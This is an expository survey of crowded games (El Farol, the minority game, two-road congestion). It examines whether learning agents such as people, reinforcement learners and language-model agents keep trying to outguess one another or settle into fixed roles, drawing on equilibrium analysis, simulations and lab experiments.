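# Whether learning AI agents in crowded environments stay strategic or settle into fixed heuristics

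## Crowded games and what counts as strategic

A crowded game is a repeated game in which a choice becomes less rewarding as more agents make it. Commuters play one every morning when they choose between two roads, and firms play one when they decide whether to enter a small market. *The Minority Game*, Moro's introduction to the subject for physicists, adds the examples of data packets that travel faster through little-used routers and animals that feed best where few others are feeding. Software agents have begun to make such choices for people. The question is whether agents that learn as they play keep working out what the others will do or end up repeating a fixed choice or rule.

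Suppose fifty people drive from the same suburb to the same business district by either of two identical roads. If they all expect the north road to be clear, they all take it and it jams. If they all foresee that jam, they all take the south road, which jams instead. Economists call such situations congestion games. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, writes that the players have to "coordinate to differentiate", because any expectation they share proves wrong once they all act on it.

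In some other games, reasoning further about what the others will do leads to a final answer. In the game economists call the beauty contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should name more than 67. If nobody does, nobody should name more than 44, and the same reasoning continues until it stops at 0. With the two roads, each further step switches the answer between north and south, so the reasoning never settles. Kets concludes that no action in such a game is best in advance, and that whether a method of choosing is sensible depends only on the methods the other players use.

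### Three versions of the problem

The best-known version comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Every week, 100 people each decide whether to go to a bar on the night it offers entertainment. Going is better than staying home if at most 60 people go, and worse if more do. (Arthur wrote "fewer than 60", but the usual version also counts exactly 60 as uncrowded.) Staying home is equally good however many people go. The people cannot confer, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

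In the El Farol bar problem, which Arthur based on a bar in Santa Fe, people go only if they expect the bar not to be crowded. Suppose the last five weekly attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects next week to match the last predicts 35 and goes. Another person, who expects attendance to swing to the other side of 50, predicts 65 and stays home. A third has noticed what looks like a five-week cycle, predicts 76, and also stays home. All three predictions are reasonable, and the past figures can't settle which is right, because next week's attendance depends on how many people reason in each way.

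In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides. Those on the less-chosen side get a point and the rest get nothing. The odd number ensures that there is a minority and that winners are always fewer than losers, which is why the review *Minority Games* (2008) classes it as a negative-sum game. There is no safe option like staying at home, because both sides carry a risk that comes entirely from the other players.

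Payoffs change more gradually in the two-road congestion game. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave a version of it to people and to language models in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. In their version, a road that carries *n* of the *N* drivers takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. If 50 drivers split evenly, each takes 60 minutes. If 47 choose one road and 3 choose the other, the 47 take 95.2 minutes each and the 3 take 24.8. The average journey is 60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes, where *p* is the share of drivers on one road, so the time lost to an uneven split grows with the square of the imbalance.

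### Pure and mixed equilibria

In a pure equilibrium, each player takes a fixed action and nobody gains by switching alone. At El Farol, this happens whenever exactly 60 people are in the bar, because a guest who left would give up a good evening and a sixty-first guest would make the bar too crowded to enjoy. On the two roads, it happens when 25 drivers take each road. A driver who switched would be the twenty-sixth on the other road and need 61.6 minutes instead of 60.

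In the minority game, any split in which the smaller side is as large as it can be is a pure equilibrium, yet the players in the majority get nothing and would lose nothing by moving. With three players on red and two on blue, a red player who moves to blue makes blue the majority and loses again. Linde (2012), in *Experimenting with new combinations of old ideas*, a thesis that includes a large minority-game experiment, doubts that such a split would last, because the losers lose nothing by switching and the winners, expecting them to switch, may move first. It is also unclear how the players would reach one of these equilibria, since there are many and nothing distinguishes one from another. By Kets's formula, five players have 20 pure equilibria and 101 players have about 4 × 10²⁹.

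In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every player randomises with the same probability. For the minority game and the two roads, that probability is one half. At El Farol, it is the probability that makes going and staying home equally attractive, which depends on how much better a quiet bar is than home and how much worse a crowded one is. If the other players are all flipping coins, red and blue are equally good for the remaining player, who therefore cannot gain by doing anything else. In *The Minority of Three-Game*, an experiment by Chmura and colleagues with three players at a time, only a quarter of the participants randomised perfectly, so this equilibrium may not describe people well.

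Five players are enough to show what randomising costs. If each flips a fair coin, there are 32 equally likely ways for the round to fall out, and Linde gives the resulting shares:

| Split | Ways out of 32 | Share of rounds | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 20 | 62.5% | 2 |
| 4–1 | 10 | 31.25% | 1 |
| 5–0 | 2 | 6.25% | 0 |

The average number of winners is 2 × 0.625 + 1 × 0.3125, or about 1.56 a round. Over 100 rounds, that gives each of the five players an average of 31.25 points. In a pure equilibrium, two players win every round and the average is 40. But if the same three players stay on red for all 100 rounds, the two on blue get 100 points each and the other three get none. All five could get 40 points each only by taking turns in the minority, which Linde thinks is very hard to arrange without communication, even in a small group.

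When drivers choose between the two roads by coin flip, random imbalances add only 40/*N* minutes to the average journey. For 50 drivers, that raises it from 60 minutes to 60.8, so drivers who average much more than 61 minutes are doing worse than if they had chosen at random. Coin-flippers lose more in the five-player minority game, where they miss more than a fifth of the available points.

Physicists measure the same thing by volatility, which is the variance of the difference in numbers between the two sides, divided by the number of players. In the five-player game the difference is 1, 3 or 5, with the shares in the table, so the average squared difference under coin flips is 1 × 0.625 + 9 × 0.3125 + 25 × 0.0625 = 5. Dividing by five players gives a volatility of 1, and coin-flippers get the same value in a group of any size. The best possible value is 1/*N*, here 0.2, which requires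 the sides to be always as even as an odd number allows. A value above 1 means that the players are moving together, which harms them.

Volatility can be a misleading measure outside the minority game. In that game, the two sides are interchangeable and the difference between them averages out to zero, so variance around the average measures the same thing as distance from an even split. But if 50 drivers stay split 47 to 3 between two roads, the variance is zero even though nearly all of them are in the jam. For two-road runs, the better measure is the one Ezaki and colleagues report, the average distance of a road's share from one half, which is 0.44 in this case.

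### Four things that "settle" can mean

Volatility describes the group's behavior and does not show whether any single player has stopped thinking. Determining that requires a clear definition of "settle", which can mean at least four different things.

An agent may settle into a fixed role, taking the same action every round whatever happens. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, predicts that a population of a simple kind of learner in the El Farol game will end up divided between agents who always go and agents who almost never do. This division is called sorting.

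An agent may instead settle on a fixed rule, an unchanging map from recent history to action. Challet and Zhang gave their players rules in the form of small tables. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight possible histories of which side won. A table lists an action for each history, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Two of them list the same action in every row, so a fixed role is a special case of a fixed rule. An agent using any other table may switch sides as the history changes, even though its table stays the same. In the physics literature, an agent is called "frozen" when it never again changes its table, and Kets points out that such an agent does not necessarily repeat the same action.

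An agent is settled in a still weaker sense if only its way of updating rules is fixed. The standard player in the minority game holds several tables, keeps a running score of how well each would have picked the winning side, and acts on the one with the highest score. The table it uses can change every round, but its method of choosing one never does. Almost any computer program is settled in this sense from the first round, so the finding is uninformative for machines. It is still worth testing in people, who can give up one way of learning for another.

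Finally, attendance figures alone cannot show that individual agents have settled, because the total may be steady while individuals keep changing. Arthur (1994) holds in *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem*, the working-paper version of the bar article, that the agents' beliefs "never settle down" even though they collectively converge to a stable pattern. In the published article, he compares this to "a forest whose contours do not change, but whose individual trees do". Experiments with people give the comparison some support. Kets reports that in market-entry games the number of entrants quickly comes close to equilibrium, but individual players keep varying their choices, and this variation does not decrease with experience.

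The reverse also happens, and the totals can swing widely while every driver's rule stays fixed. If all fifty drivers follow the rule "change roads after a slow day" and start split 29 to 21, the 29 on the busier road have a slow day and switch while the 21 stay. The next morning all fifty are on one road, and the day after they are all on the other. The number of drivers on each road then alternates between zero and fifty.

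### Three tests of strategic play

An agent plays strategically when it bases its choices on a forecast of what others will do and revises that forecast when their behavior changes. Nobody can observe this directly, but three tests give evidence about it.

One test is whether the agent changes its behavior when the others change theirs. A player in a fixed role fails it. An experimenter can replace some of the other players, or can look for the response in ordinary play, as Ezaki and colleagues did when they computed how often each driver changed roads after a slow day and after a fast one. But a driver who follows the rule "change roads after a slow day" passes easily, reacting to crowding with no idea that there are other drivers. The test can also fail a good forecaster. A player who has correctly worked out that the others have stopped switching has no reason to switch. Until the others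 start again, that player looks the same as one who has stopped paying attention, so the test is informative only when the others change.

Another test is whether the choice depends on a forecast of what others will do. The easiest way to find out is to ask. Ezaki and colleagues required their language-model agents to give a one-sentence reason with each choice, but they warn that these reasons "do not independently establish internal reasoning", and people's answers to questionnaires deserve similar caution. A better method is to change only the forecast. In the same experiments, some populations received a daily tip naming the emptier road, and others received the tip with an added sentence saying that many drivers were expected to see it and switch. If choices change when the sentence is added, they depend on it, but it is harder to tell whether the agent treats the sentence as a forecast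 about other drivers or merely as a negative comment about the named road.

Linde had participants write their strategies as lists of if-statements, which a computer then played for them. This shows the whole rule, including any randomization, but not why the participant chose it. Someone might write "stay put after losing" because they expect the other losers to leave, or simply out of inertia. Kets describes drivers in an earlier road experiment who followed this contrarian rule and others who followed its opposite, "move after losing". The contrarian drivers stayed because they expected others to switch. If they keep staying after the others have stopped switching, they are now acting out of habit.

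The remaining test is to calculate whether the agent is passing up a profitable switch. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road who switched alone would need 26.4 minutes instead of 95.2. This calculation assumes that nobody else switches, but the driver may expect others to. A driver who believes that forty others are about to move is right, given that belief, to stay. If the forty don't move, the driver's forecast was wrong, but the driver was still acting on one. One such morning is therefore little evidence that the driver follows a fixed heuristic. Fifty in a row would be much stronger evidence, because a strategic driver would have revised the forecast by then.

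Passing this test can be just as uninformative. In a pure equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so a player who pressed "red" every round without thinking passes, as does one who reasoned carefully. Some switches also only look profitable. After a 3–2 round the three losers can see that the other side won, but if any one of them had chosen that side, it would have lost. Physicists call this effect of an agent's own choice on the outcome market impact. The standard minority-game player ignores it when scoring tables that it did not use, and Kets shows that the resulting bias does not disappear even in very large groups. An observer who ignores market impact will make the same mistake and wrongly conclude that players missed profitable switches.

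A good case for strategic play needs to meet both of the first two tests, with evidence that agents respond to others and some sign that a forecast produces the response. Unused switches are better evidence of how good the forecasts are than of whether play is strategic.

### Who is learning

The tests have to apply to three different kinds of player. People are the least controlled of the three because they bring their own habits to the laboratory, and experimenters can decide only what to show them. In *A laboratory experiment on the minority game*, for instance, Bottazzi and Devetag (2003) had fixed groups of five play for 100 periods, and varied how many past outcomes the players could see and how much they learned about the other players.

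Reinforcement learners are programs that attach a number to each action, adjust it based on results, and favour actions with better numbers. The one Ezaki and colleagues used as a baseline starts with an estimate of 60 minutes for either road. After each journey, it moves its estimate for the chosen road three-tenths of the way towards the actual journey time. If the north road takes 90 minutes, the estimate for that road rises from 60 to 69, and at a typical setting the chance of choosing it again the next day falls from 50% to about 29%. Q-learning, a widely used method, is similar but keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation.

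In this simple form, the learner needs to know only its own payoffs. Whitehead thinks this suits El Farol, because people who stay home do not find out how their evening at the bar would have gone. It also means the learner does not forecast what others will do. Other drivers affect its estimates only by slowing its trips. Some learning programs do forecast. In fictitious play, an agent tallies what the others have done so far and picks the best reply. This requires more information, since the agent must know the payoff rule and see what the others chose. The table-scoring player of the minority game falls between the two. Like a forecaster, it gives credit to tables it did not use, but it does not account for how the others would have responded.

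A language-model agent's choices come from a large language model prompted with the rules and the recent history. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, adapted their prompt from the script of an earlier experiment with people. In it, they tell the model that 18 drivers will choose routes for 40 rounds, and that one route costs 210 plus 10 for every driver who takes it. The agents in the Tokyo study by Ezaki and colleagues receive the rules, their own roads and travel times over the last five days, and the day's traffic broadcast. Each decision is a new call to the model, which has no memory of earlier calls and whose weights, the numbers set in training, do not change. The agent can therefore adapt only to what is in the prompt, and it has no record of what happened six days ago unless the experimenter includes it.

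Strictly speaking, such an agent always follows a fixed rule, since the same prompt gives the same odds of each choice on day 50 as on day 2. It can still be strategic, because a fixed map from history to action can include a forecast, just as a chess program that never changes can respond to each opponent's moves. The tests, especially the second, are therefore needed to tell whether these agents are strategic.

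Bounded rationality is the idea that agents choose sensibly within the limits of what they can know and work out, instead of calculating a perfect answer. Arthur gives two reasons why players can't calculate one in a game like El Farol. The reasoning soon becomes too complicated, and players can't count on each other to complete it. They therefore have to guess at one another's choices.

Researchers disagree about how such players behave in the long run. On one view, they keep trying to outguess one another, because any predictable pattern attracts agents whose responses disrupt it. On another, they settle into fixed roles, because they increasingly favor actions that have worked for them, until hardly any agent still uses both actions. On a third view, the outcome depends on the mix of agents, because whether forecasting works better than repeating the same action depends on what the rest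 of the population is doing.

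## The view that learners keep trying to outguess one another

The argument that learners will keep trying to outguess one another starts from the fact that a forecast turns out wrong if everyone shares it and acts on it. In the El Farol bar problem, if all 100 people expect 60 or fewer to come, everyone goes, and if they all expect more than 60, nobody does. Arthur writes that "expectations will be forced to differ".

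In the beauty contest, 0 is still the best choice after everyone has worked it out, so players who reason well can settle on it. But at El Farol, a good forecasting method loses its value as other people adopt it, so anyone who notices this has a reason to look for another.

This argument covers only forecasts of a definite number. If everyone instead believes that each of the others will go with a particular probability, they can all be right. This is the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Arthur doubts that people reach such an answer by deduction, because psychologists find that people are only moderately good at deduction but very good at spotting patterns. He thinks that in complicated situations, people try several simple hypotheses, act on the one that has worked best, and drop it after it has failed often enough.

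### Arthur's simulation

Arthur tested the idea in a computer simulation. He wrote several dozen predictors, which are formulas that forecast attendance from past figures. One averages the last four weeks, one extends the trend of the last eight, and one always predicts 67. He made many copies of each and gave each of the 100 agents a random set of, for example, 6, 12 or 23 predictors. Each week, an agent uses whichever of its predictors has been most accurate so far and goes to the bar if the forecast is below 60. All the agents then learn the true attendance and update the accuracy records of all their predictors, including those they did not use. Nothing in the simulation is random after the predictors are assigned.

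Attendance averaged 60 but fluctuated from week to week. Regular cycles soon disappeared. If the bar tended to fill up every third week, agents whose predictors detected three-week cycles stayed home on those nights, which broke the cycle. On average, 40% of the predictors in use forecast attendance above 60 and 60% forecast attendance below it, but the set of predictors in use kept changing.

Arthur explains the 40–60 split by imagining a departure from it. If 70% of the forecasts were above 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Predictors that forecast attendance near 30 would then have the best records, more agents would act on them, and attendance would rise. He found the same pattern with different kinds and numbers of predictors, although he did not prove that it must appear. The pattern would not appear if every predictor forecast attendance below 60, since everyone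 would then go every week. He also expected more intelligent predictors to make no qualitative difference.

Arthur built forecasting and revision into his agents, so the simulation shows only what follows if learners forecast, not whether real learners do.

### One round of the minority game by hand

Challet and Zhang reduced this kind of learning to a few steps. Their rules are the tables already described. A memory of *m* rounds allows 2^(2^*m*) possible rules, which is 16 when *m* is 2 and more than four billion when *m* is 5. Before the game, each player draws a few rules at random and keeps them throughout. After every round, each rule that gave the winning side gains a point, whether or not the player used it, and the player then follows whichever of their rules has the most points.

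Take a game with five players and *m* = 2, in which one of the players holds these two rules:

| Last two winning sides, older first | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | blue | red |
| red, blue | red | blue |
| blue, red | blue | blue |
| blue, blue | red | blue |

Both rules have 6 points, and the player has picked Rule 1 by tossing a coin. Red won the round before last and blue won the last one, so the player follows the second row and chooses red. Two of the other four players also choose red and two choose blue, so blue wins with two players against three. Rule 2 listed blue for this history and moves up to 7 points, while Rule 1 stays at 6, so the player switches to Rule 2. Blue has now won the last two rounds, and the player chooses blue, whereas Rule 1 would have given red.

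Because of market impact, the player could not have won the point that Rule 2 received. If the player had chosen blue, blue would have had three players and red would have won.

Every other rule that listed blue after "red, blue" has also gained a point. The next time that history comes up, more players are likely to be following a rule that lists blue, so blue is more likely to be the crowded side and lose. This is the simplest form of the outguessing view, and it doesn't require any player to be clever.

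Challet and Zhang apply the same reasoning to fixed roles. If a group of players always chose red, the others would find that red won less often and would lean towards blue, until always choosing red gave no special advantage. They compare this to financial markets, where traders remove any obvious opportunity by exploiting it. They also tracked the average score of every rule over 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rounds and found that the scores drew closer together as the game went on, so that all the rules were equally good in the long run.

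That result supports the claim that no rule stays ahead of the others, but it also means that none stays behind, including the fixed roles "always red" and "always blue". A player who adopted one of these roles would have no lasting reason to give it up. Challet and Zhang also point out that their players cannot choose at random, so the model leaves out the one rule that still works when everyone uses it.

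### When learning overshoots

Mathematicians have found a more general reason why learners keep changing their choices. In *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019), a very large population of drivers chooses between two roads, and the travel time on each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard method in machine learning. Each driver has a probability of taking each road. After every trip, the driver multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's travel time, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. The learning rate ε sets how strongly drivers react to travel times.

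If *x* is the share of drivers on the first road today, tomorrow's share is

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) · e^(*a*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the equilibrium share, at which both roads have the same travel time. With travel times scaled suitably, *a* is *N* · ln(1/(1 − ε)), so it rises with both the number of drivers and how fast they learn. If the share is off by a small amount *d* one day, it is off by (1 − *ab*(1 − *b*)) · *d* the next. The error shrinks if *a* is below 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)). Above that threshold, drivers correct so strongly that they create a larger error on the other side.

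For two identical roads, *b* is one half and the threshold for *a* is 8. If 60% of drivers start on the first road and *a* is 4, the share falls to 50.1% the next day, which is almost an even split. If *a* is 12, the share goes from 60% to 31%, 81%, 9% and 93% over the next four days, then alternates between about 7% and 93%.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that with identical roads the share always converges to one half when *a* is 8 or less, provided both roads start with some traffic. Above 8, almost every starting share leads to a two-day cycle like the one just described. If the roads differ, so that the equilibrium is not an even split, a large enough *a* always produces chaos. Cycles of every length then exist, along with an uncountable set of chaotic starting shares. The paths from any two shares in this set repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again, but the theorem does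 not guarantee that a typical starting share belongs to the set. Even in the chaotic cases, the long-run average share on each road is exactly the equilibrium share, much as attendance in Arthur's simulation averages 60.

According to Chotibut and colleagues, no fixed learning rate is small enough to prevent this, because adding drivers can always push *a* over the threshold. That result assumes that road capacity stays the same as traffic grows. In the two-road game of Ezaki and colleagues, journey times depend only on the share of drivers on each road, so adding drivers does not change *a*. With journey times measured in minutes, the same calculation gives that game a threshold learning rate of about 0.05 for any number of drivers.

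Drivers could also learn more slowly as they gain experience. This helps if the population is constant, but it may take a very long time, and a population that grows fast enough can cancel the effect. Even small groups can fail to settle. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights did not settle and performed worse than a simple greedy method.

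*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) reviews later versions of the model and reports that complex behaviour persists when agents learn at different rates, as real drivers do, or adjust their rates over time. Letting old experience fade can prevent chaos under certain conditions. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) considers roads whose travel times rise as a power of the traffic, and concludes that at ordinary learning rates the unstable phase lasts a long time before any long-run guarantee applies. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) finds that in some chaotic cases of the same two-road model, a stable distribution describes how often the traffic share falls in each range over a long run, even though its day-to-day path looks erratic.

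Instability also appears in games unrelated to roads. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) studies games whose payoffs are drawn at random and then stay fixed while the players learn. The players use a form of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists fit to human play. Each player keeps a score for every action. Every round, the player shrinks the old scores slightly and adds what each action would have earned against the others' current behaviour. The player is then more likely to choose actions with higher scores.

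Players with short memories settled on a single equilibrium, but those with long memories and conflicting interests usually did not settle at all. For games with very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated that the range of settings without a stable outcome grows roughly as √(e(*p* − 1)), where *p* is the number of players, which makes it about ten times as large for 100 players as for two. They could check this by simulation only for two to five players. The prediction fitted well for two players with 50 actions each and less well for five players with four actions each. They also tested for chaos only indirectly, counting a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat after 500,000 steps.

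This is weaker evidence about crowded games than the road model, because a game with random payoffs lacks the regular structure of a crowded game, where the payoff from a choice always falls as more players make it. Kets points out that congestion games are potential games, a class for which economists have proved that many learning processes reach an equilibrium. Sanders and colleagues stress that they studied one family of learning rules in games with many actions, whereas the minority game and the two-road game have only two.

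### Restless players who do not forecast

Instability, even where it is certain, does not show that agents are trying to outguess one another. In the example where the share of drivers on a road alternates between 7% and 93%, nearly all drivers change roads every day, but their learning rule reacts to past delays and contains no forecast of what the other drivers will do next. A driver who spotted the pattern and always took the road that was about to empty would face about one-seventh of the delay under an even split, while the population as a whole faces about 74% more delay than under an even split. The pattern lasts only because no driver looks for it, and if enough of them began to forecast, they would break the cycle.

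Staying on one road would also beat this kind of learning. Each road carries half the traffic on average, so if one driver took the same road every day while the others kept switching, that driver's average travel time would be the same as under an even split. Chotibut and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the share of traffic on each road keeps fluctuating, drivers spend more time travelling in the long run than they would have by staying on a single road. So the claim that no rule can stay good in a crowd is false in this model.

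The minority game needs a different test because its players do consult the past. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna replaced the real history with a random sequence of past winners, drawn anew each round. All the players saw the same sequence and looked it up in their rules as usual, but points still depended on which side really won. In simulations with 101 players holding two rules each, volatility was the same as with the true history at every memory length he plotted. When each player received a different fake history, the group did no better than if everyone had chosen at random. Cavagna concluded that these players cannot be predicting what comes next from an understanding of the past.

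Later work corrected part of this result. Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, showed that real and fake histories give different results in games where the winning side is partly predictable from the history. In those games, real play produces some histories more often than others, and volatility is lower than with fake histories. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* reports another difference in very crowded games, where there are many players for each possible history. Neither correction shows that players need a true record of the past to behave as they do, and Challet and Marsili still describe the two versions as qualitatively similar.

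Cavagna's conclusion goes a little too far in another way. A fake history contains no information about earlier rounds, but if everyone sees it and responds to it, it helps predict what the others will do. A player could learn that red tends to be crowded after a certain signal, even if the signal is meaningless. The scores capture a little of this, which may be why a shared signal helps the group and private ones do not. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that these players succeed by finding trends in past results, but they may still forecast in a more limited way, by holding a few random rules and using whichever happens to have fitted the others' behaviour best.

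Arthur's agents are more plausibly strategic, since they explicitly forecast attendance and change their forecasts when these fail. But someone who saw only the weekly attendance could not tell them apart from players who just react to their last result.

There is also some evidence that constant revision does not help players. Challet and Zhang found that the players who changed rules most often tended to win least often, and that players did worse on average when they had more rules to choose from. They suggest that players switch to a rule because it has a slight lead in points, then find that it does worse than expected once they use it. Linde found something similar when strategies written by people competed in an evolutionary simulation. The surviving strategies changed sides only after a long run of losses, and even then with a small probability.

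## The view that learners settle into fixed roles

The case for settling begins with drivers choosing between roads. If they switch one at a time, and only when it shortens their own journey, they must eventually stop switching. This may not happen if they switch simultaneously, since fifty drivers who all react to the same slow morning can overshoot day after day.

### Why one-at-a-time moves come to an end

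In a version of the two-road game with four drivers instead of fifty, a road takes 40 minutes with one driver on it, 60 with two, 80 with three and 100 with four. Each road's total is the sum of these times from one driver up to the number now on the road. The game's potential is the sum of the two totals.

| Drivers on north and south road | Potential | If one more driver moves from north to south |
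|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | (40 + 60 + 80 + 100) = 280 | 100 minutes becomes 40, a saving of 60 |
| 3 and 1 | (40 + 60 + 80) + 40 = 220 | 80 minutes becomes 60, a saving of 20 |
| 2 and 2 | (40 + 60) + (40 + 60) = 200 | 60 minutes becomes 80, a loss of 20 |

Each move lowers the potential by exactly the time the mover saves. When a driver switches roads, the old road's sum loses its last term, which is the driver's old journey time, and the new road's sum gains a term equal to the new journey time. The potential differs from the drivers' total journey time, which falls by 120 minutes with the first move because the three drivers left behind also save 20 minutes each.

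The same method works for any number of drivers and roads, provided that the time on a road depends only on how many drivers use it. Since there are only finitely many ways to divide the drivers, the potential cannot keep falling. Once no single move can lower it, no driver can gain by switching alone, and the drivers have reached a pure equilibrium. If fifty drivers start out split 47 to 3, reaching equilibrium takes 22 moves. Kets credits the general result to the economists Monderer and Shapley and notes that it also covers the minority game.

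The potential argument is weak because it assumes that drivers move one at a time. If all four drivers on the north road leave it together, the potential is 280 before and after, and nobody saves any time. Players in a repeated crowded game choose simultaneously, which is how the fast learners in the road model ended up in cycles and chaos. The argument therefore supports settling only for learners who adjust in small steps, so that few of them change their behaviour at once.

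### How reinforcement sorts a population

Some common learning rules do take small steps. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) studies a game in which six players decide each round whether to enter a market. Staying out pays $8. Entering pays $8 + 2(2.1 − *m*), where *m* is the number of entrants, so two entrants get $8.20 each but three get $6.20. In every pure equilibrium, two players always enter and four always stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22.

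Their simplest learner keeps a running total for each action and adds the payoff each time it chooses that action. The probability of entering is the entry total divided by the sum of both totals. If both totals are 40, a payoff of $8.20 for entering raises that probability from 50% to 54.6%. If both have grown to 440, the same payoff raises it only to 50.5%, so the probability changes less as the learner gains experience.

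Such learners drift away from equal probabilities because small differences between them tend to grow. Suppose all six enter with probability 0.22, and a run of luck raises one player's probability to 0.32. Each of the other five now faces 1.2 other entrants on average instead of 1.1, so they earn 20 cents less by entering than by staying out, and they learn to enter less often. If their probabilities drop to 0.20, the lucky player faces only 1.0 other entrants on average and earns 20 cents more by entering than by staying out, so that player learns to enter even more often.

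Duffy and Hopkins proved that this process ends in a pure equilibrium with probability one, as long as the market's capacity (here 2.1) is not a whole number. Their proof uses a function of all the players' probabilities, related to the potential, that learning tends to increase. Its local maxima are the pure equilibria, and at every mixed equilibrium some change in the probabilities would increase it further. They proved nearly the same result for a form of fictitious play in which players also consider the payoff they would have received from the action they did not choose. If those players respond sharply enough to payoffs, they end up close to a pure equilibrium, with a little randomness remaining in their choices.

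The proof does not establish how long this takes. As they learn, players can first approach a mixed equilibrium and stay near it for a long time before they separate. *The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting* (2015) examines the same two kinds of learner in large populations and finds that the number of entrants approaches capacity quickly, while sorting becomes noticeable much later. An observer who stopped early would see a steady total and individuals still varying their choices, and might conclude that they always would.

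Duffy and Hopkins had nine groups of six students play 100 rounds to see whether people sort into fixed roles within a feasible time. Three groups saw only their own payoffs and did not know they were playing against other people. Three knew the payoff rule and learned after each round how many players had entered. The last three also saw each player's choice, listed by identification number.

Only groups that saw individual choices reached a pure equilibrium and stayed there, one from round 54 and another from round 85. The third such group stayed in equilibrium for just seven rounds, although four of its six players were in fixed roles by the end. In the groups that saw only their own payoffs, three or four players stayed out at least 90% of the time in the last ten rounds, but the others were still varying their choices in most cases. Duffy and Hopkins also measured inequality in entries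 with an index that is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.667 if two players make all the entries. Over the last ten rounds, the index averaged 0.62 with own payoffs only, 0.50 with totals and 0.65 with individual choices.

These results point towards the settling view, but neither learning model explains the differences between treatments. In both models, only the total number of entrants matters, so seeing who entered should have made no difference, but it did. One group's play suggests a possible reason. Three players competed for the two places in the market, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 in rounds 31 to 40, when any of them could have earned $8 by staying out. Then one of them gave up, and the roles stayed fixed until the end. Players in that group may have reached their fixed roles by working out who would not back down, but Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case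 of such a contest.

Whitehead extended the theory to El Farol, where payoffs drop all at once when the sixty-first guest arrives rather than declining gradually. He proved that reinforcement learners there also end up in a pure equilibrium. His explanation is that people who seldom go are usually disappointed when they do, while regulars usually enjoy themselves and so keep coming.

Suppose 60 people go every week and the other 40 each go with a probability of 1%. The regulars have a good evening whenever none of the 40 turns up, which happens about two weeks in three. An occasional visitor never has one, because their presence brings attendance to at least 61. Everyone in the bar on a given night has the same experience, so this difference arises because the occasional visitors are there only on nights when their own attendance helps overcrowd the bar.

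### Players who count their own effect

The standard minority-game player looks like a counterexample to this. The game has a potential, yet when there are many players for each possible history, they keep changing tables indefinitely. In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina attributed this to the players ignoring their market impact.

In their version, each winner gains and each loser loses as many points as the difference in size between the two sides. After a three-to-two split, the standard scoring method credits a losing player's unused table with a one-point gain if it listed the other side. But the player would have lost a point by using that table, so the method overrates it by two points.

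This two-point error arises whenever the tables disagree, whatever the size of the groups. Two tables drawn at random disagree about half the time, so an unused table gets about one point too many per round on average. Marsili and colleagues therefore gave the table in use a bonus, η, each round. A bonus of 0 gives the standard player, and a bonus of 1 cancels the bias on average. They also studied players who score every table by what it would really have earned.

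Players who do the full calculation each settle permanently on one table, and together they reach a pure equilibrium. Marsili and colleagues showed that, in very large populations, these players' learning steadily lowers volatility, which plays the same role here as the potential does on the roads. There are a huge number of pure equilibria, and the players' initial opinions of their tables determine which one they reach. The result with η = 1 is almost the same.

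Standard players instead make the shared signal (a random stand-in for the history) less useful for predicting the winning side. When each player has two tables and there are fewer than about 34 possible signals for every 100 players, the signal stops predicting the winning side at all. No table then has a lasting advantage, and players keep swapping because they overrate whichever table they are not using. When a signal comes up again, they tend to do the opposite of what they did last time. With more signals per player, some standard players do settle on one table, so players who ignore their own effect on the outcome do not always keep switching.

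In the crowded case, volatility drops abruptly as soon as the bonus η rises above zero, in some simulations by several orders of magnitude. A player's average payoff also rises as η goes from 0 to 1, if the other players' behaviour is held constant.

In this model, players who make the more sophisticated calculation behave in a more fixed way. The others keep switching tables because they misjudge what the other table would have earned them. Players who correct this mistake find that switching would not have helped, so they stay at their table. Constant switching is therefore a sign of less sophisticated reasoning here, although it can look like an attempt to outguess the other players.

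Staying at one table does not show that a player is sophisticated either, because a simple habit of favouring the table in use has the same effect as the bonus and requires no calculation. If η is above 1, players still stick to one table, but they may have settled there through early luck, and it may not be their best. Either way, they have settled on a fixed rule, but not necessarily on a fixed role.

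### Q-learners in the minority game

Q-learning programs look a little further ahead than these players. They value an action by its immediate reward plus a share of the reward expected from the situation it leads to. The learning rate sets how much weight the latest result gets, and the discount factor sets how much future rewards count. Another setting determines how often the program explores, meaning that it tries an action other than the one it currently values most.

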